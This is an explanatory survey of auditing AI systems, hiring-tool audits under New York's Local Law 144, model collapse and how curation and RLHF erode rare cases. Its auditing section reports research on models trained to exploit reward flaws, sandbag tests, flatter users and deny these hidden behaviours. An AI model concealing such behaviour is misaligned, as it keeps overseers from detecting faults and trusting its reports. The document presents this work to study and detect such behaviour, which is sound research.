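The corrected estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 3%, the estimate would be 7.0%, and if it were 5%, the estimate would be 3.6%. The correction also widens the margin of error. With 1,000 reports, the margin is about 1.6 percentage points for the observed 7% and about 2.8 points for the corrected figure. The formula can even give a negative estimate, if the auditor flags a smaller share of reports than the assumed false alarm rate.

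Having a second expert check the 70 flagged reports is often simpler. If the expert confirms the 32 real errors and rejects the rest, the false alarm rate no longer matters, and dividing 32 by the 60% detection rate gives about 53 errors, or 5.3%. The auditor's detection rate still has to be measured separately, for instance with planted errors.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Sampling works when an auditor would recognise a failure on seeing it, but less well when each answer looks reasonable and only the pattern across answers is suspicious, such as a slight preference for one country's interests. To test whether auditors can detect such behaviour, researchers train it into a model and don't tell the auditors what it is.

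In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, but another experiment that year, by Taylor and colleagues, gives some indication. Access to outputs alone was not enough for auditors to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

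Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe both experiments in *AuditBench* and point out that AI auditors can repeat such a test, while a team of people can't once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues had AI agents audit Marks's model in 2025, and Sheshadri's team extended this approach to 56 models.

Each of these models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents that described it, and was then trained not to admit to it. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

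With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It did much better when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for it. The best method succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. It had the target model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which may bring out things the target has learned to hide in conversation. Giving the auditor the same technique without the second model's help made almost no difference, partly because the auditor never used the technique in two-thirds of its attempts.

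Tools that read or altered the target model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with stronger training against confessing. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed these false leads.

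These success rates are generous because the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment also can't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. A stronger AI auditor would probably do better. However, the researchers instilled these behaviours through brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges by accident.

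Different methods also worked better for different behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the auditor detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but detected a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read conversations produced by Petri, another AI auditing tool, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the habit of agreeing with mistakes in 41.

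### Outputs only, or weights and records as well

Most outside evaluators of leading AI models can only send inputs and read outputs. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from three deeper kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs in response to the auditor's inputs |
| Grey-box | Also some of the model's written reasoning, output probabilities or internal activity |
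| White-box | Also the model's weights (its internal numbers), full internal activity and design |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions with fewer safeguards |

Auditors can't answer many of their questions from a system's outputs alone. Testing a chatbot doesn't reveal whether its developer uses a riskier model internally, or how the chatbot would behave if its safeguards failed. It also doesn't show whether a human reviewer read a flagged conversation before closing it, which an auditor can learn only from logs.

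Records of how a company trained a model may be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. In AuditBench, tools that relied on a model's internals did worse than well-chosen prompts, but the AI auditor did not have the training data. For half of the models, the researchers instilled the behaviour with 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. An auditor who read five of these conversations at random would have a 97% chance of seeing an example. The advantage would be smaller with real training data, which is vastly larger and has effects that are harder to foresee.

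Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access to their models and records. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and privacy law or export controls may restrict the sharing of some records. An auditor who works for several companies might also pass one company's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. AI auditors could similarly work on company premises or use monitored devices. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in production.

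So far, companies have granted deeper access case by case. Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. But companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on an evaluator's questions. Training on them could make the next evaluation less informative. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

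Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit, in which the auditor accepts most of the company's statements on trust, would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take between a few weeks and a few months. For $1 million or more, an auditor could spend months gathering direct evidence, and could detect careless practices or cherry-picked test results but not a sustained effort to deceive. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out serious deception aren't feasible yet.

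### What New York's employers published

About five months after Local Law 144 took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits by 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to count, so two employers with identical software can reach different conclusions. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

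An employer might also commission an audit and not publish a bad result. The fines for not publishing could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample, and their results are probably better than those of audits overall.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 83% were missing race or sex for some applicants, which can greatly change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, then only 45 of 150 women advanced and the ratio is 0.6. Under similarly extreme assumptions, 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

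About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applicants' results, and in some cases the test data included scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit will probably find no bias however the tool treats real people. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer may post an audit that includes no data from its own applicants.

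### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that passed tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. This could mean that the auditor was lenient or that employers didn't publish the audits their tools failed, and job applicants have no way to tell which.

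Brundage and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to pay auditors the same fee whatever they find. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators who take no money can face similar pressure, because a company that dislikes their findings can deny them access to its next model. Insurers, a regulator-run fund, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits instead of the audited company, but they have interests too. An insurer, for example, has good reason to demand a strict audit, but perhaps only of the harms its policy covers.

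Auditors who are both expert and independent are also hard to find. Many specialists hold shares in AI companies or used to work for them. In other fields, an accounting firm that earns more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client may no longer count as independent, but a firm that audits only the few leading AI companies could hardly stay below that level. Brundage and colleagues propose strict rules for the lead auditor, who should hold no shares in the audited company. Under their proposal, other specialists on the team should disclose their shareholdings.

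### Auditing the human reviewers

Independence doesn't guarantee a careful review. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes two reviews of the same 32 posted audits. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a public agency rather than a firm that employers hire, found one problem. A second review, which the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025, found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the city had found, the city caught at most 1 in 17, or about 6%.

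The Comptroller's auditors used methods that would work for almost any human review stage. They judged the same cases again and made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline. 75% of the calls never reached the department, which was a serious fault because the department relied on complaints to find violations. The auditors also compared the department's procedures with what its staff did, and found that staff had not used the official enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

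The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner whose early priorities included algorithmic decision-making.

A hospital could audit its radiologists in a similar way. Suppose they review 10,000 AI-drafted reports and correct real errors in 150 of them. Auditors then check a random 600 of the other 9,850 and find errors in six, or 1%. That suggests about 98 missed errors in total, and a detection rate of

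150 / (150 + 98) ≈ 60%

Because the auditors found only six errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 81%. If they also missed some errors, the rate is lower than this calculation suggests. Auditors should interpret each image before they see the signed report, so that they don't defer to it.

Logs can help explain a low detection rate. If radiologists miss more errors when the queue is long, the hospital may need more staff. If a radiologist signs every report within seconds, they may not be reading them. Auditors should also follow a sample of corrections to see what happened next. A radiologist may have reported the same fault 20 times without anyone changing the software, in which case better detection alone won't stop it from recurring.

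Someone also has to check the auditors. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Daniel Ho of Stanford University called for external auditors who can themselves be audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body could repeat a random sample of AI audits, including some that found nothing wrong, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who had missed obvious problems. Auditors would have to record their methods and evidence in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

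## How rare cases disappear when models train on model output

AI-generated text and images enter training data in several ways. Developers use them to fill gaps in a dataset, some annotators submit them as their own work, and companies collect them from the web with other material. The next model learns from this data, and some of its outputs reach the training data of the model after it. When this loop repeats, models can degrade, which is called model collapse. The rare cases in a distribution, known as its tail, usually disappear first, and chance alone is enough to remove them.

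### Losing rare cases by chance

Suppose a developer has 1,000 real chest X-ray reports. Of these, 900 describe normal lungs, and the other 100 each describe a different rare condition. The developer trains a model that reproduces these proportions perfectly, has it write 1,000 new reports, discards the originals and trains the next model on the new ones.

The chance that a case with probability p is absent from n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance that an audit sample contains no failures. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 0.37, so about 37 of the 100 rare conditions will be missing from the new reports. The second model has no examples of them to learn from, so in this simple picture it can't produce them either unless someone adds data from another source.

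Rare conditions disappear by chance, not because the process is biased against them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that a case's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. A condition with one report in the original data has, on average, one report in the next set, but many such conditions have none and some have two or three. The counts keep changing at random, and any count that reaches zero stays there. Biologists use the same mathematics to describe how gene variants die out in small populations.

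By the tenth generation, about 84 of the 100 conditions will have disappeared. A condition that started with ten reports instead of one would have only about an 18% chance of disappearing by then. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data.

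Overall variety falls far more slowly. One way to measure it is the chance that two random outputs differ:

diversity = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of all cases)

Two outputs of the next model trace back to the same training report with probability 1/n, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate outputs of the previous model, which differ with a probability equal to the old diversity. Therefore

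expected new diversity = old diversity × (1 − 1/n)

With 1,000 reports, diversity falls by an average of 0.1% per generation and takes about 690 generations to halve. After ten generations it is only about 1% lower, although most of the rare conditions have disappeared. Reports of abnormal lungs still make up 10% of the total on average, because the few rare conditions that survive have become more common. A developer who tracked only diversity and the share of abnormal reports would therefore see almost no change.

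Real language models can sometimes produce things that were not in their training data, so a missing case is not always lost permanently. Riis's simple text models lose long, distinctive phrases first and fall back on shorter, more generic ones, which keeps their output fluent. The calculation also leaves out the people who choose which outputs to keep, whose choices can speed up or slow down the loss.

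### Errors from the model and its settings

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) treats this sampling error as the main cause of collapse and adds two others. One is limited capacity, because a model that is too simple for its data will blur some distinctions, as a single bell curve does when fitted to data with two peaks. The other is imperfect training, which may favour some solutions over better ones. More data does not remove either error. Both can also add false cases, because a model may give a high probability to something that never occurs, and the next model will learn it as if it were real.

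The settings that developers use to generate text can remove rare cases much faster than chance does. One setting, called temperature, controls how strongly the model favours likely outputs. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a rare finding a probability of 1% and the usual finding 99%. At a temperature of 0.5, the rare finding's probability becomes

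0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²) ≈ 0.01%

In a million reports, the rare finding would appear about 100 times instead of 10,000. If the next model learned that rate and used the same temperature, the finding would appear about once in 100 million reports. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely options, adding them until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%. In this example, the rare finding would never appear.

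Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that such settings prune rare events from the next training set. Generating more text reduces chance losses, because a larger sample is less likely to miss a rare case. It helps much less with losses caused by the settings, which make rare cases less likely every time the model generates text.

### Early and late collapse

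Shumailov and colleagues introduced the distinction between early and late collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tail. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have very little variety. In the X-ray example, rare conditions disappear over the first few generations, which is early collapse. If the loop continued long enough, a single kind of report would replace all the others. Each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original reports, so there is a 90% chance that the final model would describe every patient's lungs as normal.

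The researchers also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later versions wrote more of the text that the first model rated as highly likely, but also some that it would almost never have written, so a model can lose real rare cases and still produce invented ones.

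The experiment probably exaggerated the loss of rare text, because the researchers generated the training text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the X-ray example, the developer threw away the real reports after the first generation. If the developer had kept them and added each new batch, no condition could have vanished from the training data, but one might still have become much rarer. A given condition has about a 5% chance of being absent from ten synthetic batches in a row, which would reduce its share from one in 1,000 to one in 11,000.

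Adding data also limits the overall error. Suppose all batches are the same size and the first is real. By the time a developer adds the tenth batch, it makes up only a tenth of the data, so chance errors in that batch move the model's estimates only a tenth as far. They add only a hundredth as much to the squared error. A bound from Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, implies that the expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's, never exceeds

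1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

If each new batch of model output replaces the previous training data, every generation adds almost as much squared error as the first, so the tenth model's squared error is nearly ten times the first's.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in experiments. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write the next dataset. Error on the test stories rose from one generation to the next when the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, and stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old. The larger amount of data explains only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

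A limit on average error does not protect rare cases. If the error on 0.1% of cases becomes ten times as large and nothing else changes, average error rises by only 0.9%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a possible example when they trained models to generate images of faces. Even when they kept all the real photographs in the training data, later models no longer seemed to generate faces with glasses or accessories, though the faces still varied in major features such as gender. Average error also rose slowly in this experiment.

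Developers can keep old data, but the share of real data in what they collect from now on may fall. Kanabar and Gastpar show that unlabelled mixtures of real and model-generated data lose value quickly as that share falls. If 100,000 of a million new examples are real, a developer who can't tell which ones has, very roughly, the equivalent of only 10,000 real examples, because the value of the mixture depends on the square of the real share. Developers therefore have a practical reason to record where data came from.

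### The dispute over severity

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in average error counts as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, variety to shrink towards zero, or rare cases to disappear. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that adding data prevents collapse.

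Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on an unrealistic assumption, that developers delete all existing data after training each model. Even then, complete collapse could take a very long time. In the simplest mathematical model, the expected number of generations before collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by a measure of its variety. With as much text as the public web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of complete collapse.

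Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, had also worked on the study of adding data, so this is not a fully independent assessment of it. The researchers still expect some real tail data (the rare cases) to disappear, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Time to total collapse is also the wrong measure of the risk to a rare disease. In the X-ray example, about 37 conditions vanished in one generation, while overall diversity would take hundreds of generations to halve.

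*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that, in a simplified statistical setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the results on adding data, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing over many generations, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing it. Error could stay below a limit and still be higher than with only real data.

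The harm may also depend on how developers combine the data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on a mixture, but finds that a simple two-stage procedure avoids the problem. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. Both results are theoretical, and neither gives a safe percentage for a commercial language model.

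Some rapid collapses in experiments may have come from a software setting. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, repeatedly trained eight language models, with one to four billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on text the models had written. When every request in every generation used the same seed, a number that determines the software's random choices, the software kept picking the same words, and training then made those words more likely. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, and one phrase appeared in nearly every output. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 99%.

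Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. Liu and Han found signs of the shared-seed problem in the released data from one published study of collapse. They did not check how many other studies had the problem, so it is too early to attribute the field's most dramatic results to shared seeds.

### Measurements on larger models

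Recent experiments on larger models have found slow declines. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. Average scores across six benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points over the three rounds, depending on the model and how the researchers prompted it.

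To check whether the extra training itself was harmful, the researchers also trained the original models on a billion tokens from a real dataset. The smaller model's average score was 60.6% after this training and 59.7% after one round on its own text. The larger model's averages were 65.3% and 64.5%. Keeping only synthetic text with a particular level of predictability did not raise scores above the original model's.

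The study did not test rare cases separately. In one set of runs, the smaller model lost three points on factual questions and only 0.4 on exam-style questions, as might happen if obscure facts disappeared first. But the larger model lost 1.5 points on both. Each round also continued training the existing model, so it probably kept much of what it had learned from human text.

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced collapsebench, a framework that runs the whole loop of selecting data, training a model and generating new text. Researchers can change one part at a time, which should make results easier to compare. In the paper's test of continued training, accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when the share of synthetic data was high. Selecting the data more carefully reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

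The kind of synthetic data seems to matter as well. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, each for a single generation. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same average error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbooks written by another model did notably worse. Rephrasing may help keep unusual topics in the data because a rephrased page takes its subject matter from an existing web page, whereas a model writing a textbook has to supply most of the content itself.

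It is unclear whether larger models tolerate more synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers about 300 training runs with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In these runs, modest shares of synthetic data were safe, and the safe share grew with model size. But Kang and colleagues found that synthetic data became less useful as models grew, and in Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, larger models can make the damage either worse or better.

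None of these experiments measured collapse in a deployed commercial model. Today's leading models are much more capable than those of 2023, so late collapse has not set in. Developers can also guard against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies have already collected large amounts of human text, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the training mix as the standard precaution.

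Early collapse is harder to rule out because a model's average scores can rise while it gets worse at handling a rare disease or a little-used dialect. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to work out how much of it came from models. Even with that figure, they would have to test successive models on the same rare cases to find out whether anything had been lost.

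## How human selection of training data keeps or removes rare cases

People usually select from a model's output before adding it to training data, a step researchers call curation. The term "human oversight" is used for two kinds of selection that have very different effects. A radiologist might reject wrong outputs, such as draft reports describing fractures the patients don't have, or choose preferred outputs, such as the clearest reports from a batch of correct ones.

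Reviewers who remove only the reports they judge to be wrong will keep a correct report of a rare disease, as long as they recognise that it is correct. If they instead pick the reports they prefer, they can leave it out even when they know it is correct, for instance because reports on unusual diseases tend to be longer and more hesitant.

### Rejecting wrong outputs

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines how good a verifier, a person or program that accepts or rejects outputs, has to be to prevent collapse. It defines collapse as a model doing worse than the model whose output it was trained on.

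In their simplest setting, each question has two possible answers, and the model gets a share p of the questions wrong. The verifier accepts a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those accepted if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a new model trained on the accepted answers learns the correct rule if p, the share of answers that are wrong before review, is below a threshold, and the opposite rule if p is above it. Without a reviewer, the threshold is 50%. A reviewer who catches only 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 4% of right ones still raises the threshold to about 71%, because the reviewer accepts 96% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones.

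An experiment with real training runs supported this. The researchers trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. It came within 1% of the correct values about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. A verifier that accepted every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to outperform the original.

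The original model could not have done this checking itself. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60% of the problems, but the one it rated most likely was right for only 19%.

Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at selecting training data for it. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries and then trained it on a selection of them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. Llama-2's own selections worked better, possibly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

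That explanation is a reason to worry about rare cases, because they are seldom easy to learn. The experiments measured only average performance. Suppose a model gets 2% of all reports wrong but 80% of the reports on one rare disease. If the same arithmetic applies within each disease, the reviewer with the 71% threshold protects the model overall but not on that disease. For every 100 reports on it, the reviewer accepts about 19 correct reports and 32 wrong ones.

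Reviewers may also wrongly reject rare cases more often than routine ones, because a correct description of something unusual can look like a mistake. If a reviewer who means only to remove errors accepts 96% of correct routine reports but 60% of correct reports on a rare disease, the disease's share of the training data falls by more than a third each round. It would drop from 1% to about 0.1% in five rounds.

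### When the verifier is biased

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this process over many rounds, using a statistical model that estimates unknown quantities and a verifier that accepts outputs close to its own estimate of them. Filtering reduces random error in the short run because it removes outputs far from the verifier's estimate. But in the long run the model converges on that estimate, whether or not it is correct.

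Suppose the true value is 100, the model starts at 90 and the verifier's estimate is 102. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, and we ignore random error, the model moves to 96, 99, 100.5, 101.25 and then 101.6. Its error shrinks from 10 to 0.5 in three rounds and then grows towards 2. A developer who stopped checking after the third round would think the method was working. A stricter verifier would move the model towards 102 faster, but the model would still end up there.

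The model keeps improving if the verifier is unbiased, but a strongly biased verifier can leave it worse than it was at the start. Yi and colleagues consider a mild bias the most realistic case.

They also trained an image model on 500 real handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of images of each digit. The retrained model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), close to the 17.6 scored by a model trained directly on all 60,000. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse, and with weaker verifiers the images stopped improving early or got worse again. Most of the new information came from the verifier's 60,000 real images.

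The researchers set a quota for each digit because the easiest digits to generate would otherwise have dominated the training data. They suspect the verifier still rejected too many of the harder variants of each digit, which limited variety.

### Choosing preferred outputs

The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each request and lets them enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model trains on images chosen this way.

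They extend the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Each output has a reward r, which measures how much people like it, and the chance that people choose it is proportional to e^r. If people choose from a large number of outputs, the new model produces each output with probability

new probability = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r over all outputs)

The division only makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Suppose 10% of a model's images are in an unusual style, and people comparing one of these with an ordinary image choose the unusual one 40% of the time, or at odds of 2 to 3. Each round then multiplies the odds of the unusual style by 2/3. The odds start at 1 to 9, and after five rounds they are (1/9) × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0146, a share of about 1.4%.

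| Rounds of selection | Share in the unusual style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

The style almost disappears even though people choose it in two out of five comparisons. Offering fewer options slows the loss only slightly. With four images per choice, as on Midjourney, the style's share would still fall to about 2.2% in five rounds.

By the same formula, each round raises the average of e^r by its variance divided by its current average, so the average keeps rising as long as people like some outputs more than others. It can't rise above the value for the best-liked output, so the variance must shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward among those it could produce at the start. Outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another,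 so variety can survive only among them.

Selection can unintentionally favour one kind of output. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as planes and cats. A classifier then selected the images it could identify most confidently, whatever their category. It was more confident about some categories than others, and the proportions of the categories became steadily more unequal. People's choices may have similar side effects. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of one dataset of rated images that its raters came mostly from Western, educated and rich populations.

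### What mixing in real data changes

Real data keeps the unusual style's share from falling to zero. If half of the training data in each round is real, and 10% of that half is in the unusual style, the real data keeps the style's share of the total at 5% or more. The curated half contains some examples too, so the share settles at about 7.6%. If only 10% of the training data is real, the share settles at about 2.5%.

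The average reward still rises above that of the real data, so the model moves towards what people like without abandoning everything else. When Ferbach and colleagues also tried this with the confident classifier, using two-thirds real images, the ten categories stayed roughly equal. Their mathematical limit on how far the model can drift requires more real data when people choose from more options. With four options, it applies only if curated output makes up less than a quarter of the training data.

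This protection works only if the real data contains the rare case. A developer who collects new "real" images from a website where users have already voted on them may be adding the same preferences a second time.

### The same pressure inside RLHF

RLHF, which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, has a similar effect without repeated rounds of data collection. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model departs from the base model, its version before this training. For each answer y, let π(y) be its probability under the new model and π₀(y) its probability under the base model. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise the average of

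r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, this expression is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from a lower-valued answer to a higher-valued one would raise the average. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the curation formula with r divided by β. As Ferbach and colleagues point out, t rounds of selection from many options have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. The unusual style would therefore fall from 10% to 1.4% in a single RLHF run with β = 0.2.

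Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, stress that training can nearly eliminate a minority's preferred answer even if the reward model records people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer, 30% prefer another, and the base model gives both equally often. If β, the weight of the usual penalty for departing from the base model, is 0.2, the trained model gives the majority's answer about 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace this penalty with a bonus for variety, so that in theory the model gives the two answers 70% and 30% of the time. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

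### Raters' taste for predictable text

Besides liking longer answers and lists, people who rate text seem to prefer wording that is more predictable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and suggests that people find familiar text easier to process and so judge it more favourably. The study used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings, and modelled the reward as

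r(y) = true quality + α log π₀(y)

The second term rewards answers that are likely under a base model. Its estimated weight α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. At these values, raters will prefer an answer about 60% of the time if its tokens are typically twice as likely as those in an equally correct alternative. Some of this preference may be good judgement, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers can also be clearer.

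Putting this reward into the RLHF formula shows what the bias does to rare answers. The term e^(α log π₀(y)/β) equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all and cancels out. Only the exponent 1 + α/β remains, and it has the same effect as lowering the temperature when generating text. For illustration, let α be 0.6 and β be 0.3, which makes the exponent 3. If the base model gives one of two equally good answers 10% of the time and the other 90%, the trained model gives the rarer one only

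0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.14%

of the time. This example isn't a prediction, because the study estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the corresponding exponent would be only about 1.02. That can still matter, since an answer whose tokens are typically twice as likely would have its odds multiplied by four.

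The study's remedy is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each, rather than just one answer. This raised the diversity of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. The model could therefore still produce less typical answers, but it seldom did so in response to ordinary requests. A later model trained only on replies to ordinary requests would have few such answers in its training data.

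### Selecting for more than one preference

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, models each selection as following one of two conflicting preferences at random, instead of assuming that every selection follows the same preference. If the preferences differ enough, the model settles on a mixture of what each one favours most, in roughly the proportions in which developers apply them, even without real data. Anything that neither preference favours still disappears.

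A small group needs strong preferences to keep its favourite. Suppose 30% of selections come from people who prefer style B to style A at odds of R to 1, and 70% from people who prefer A to B at the same odds. When B is rare, the first group multiplies its share by about R and the second divides it by R. On average, a round of selection multiplies B's share by

0.3R + 0.7/R

This is greater than 1 only if R is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the group made 5% of the selections, its members would have to prefer B at odds of more than 19 to 1.

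Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using a classifier to select images of particular categories. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one category and about 2.3 if the ten categories are equally common.

| Preferences used for selection | Entropy after retraining |
|---|---|
| One | 0.03 |
| Two, applied 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 |
| Two, applied 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 |
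| Two, applied equally | 1.10 |
| Five, applied equally | 1.69 |

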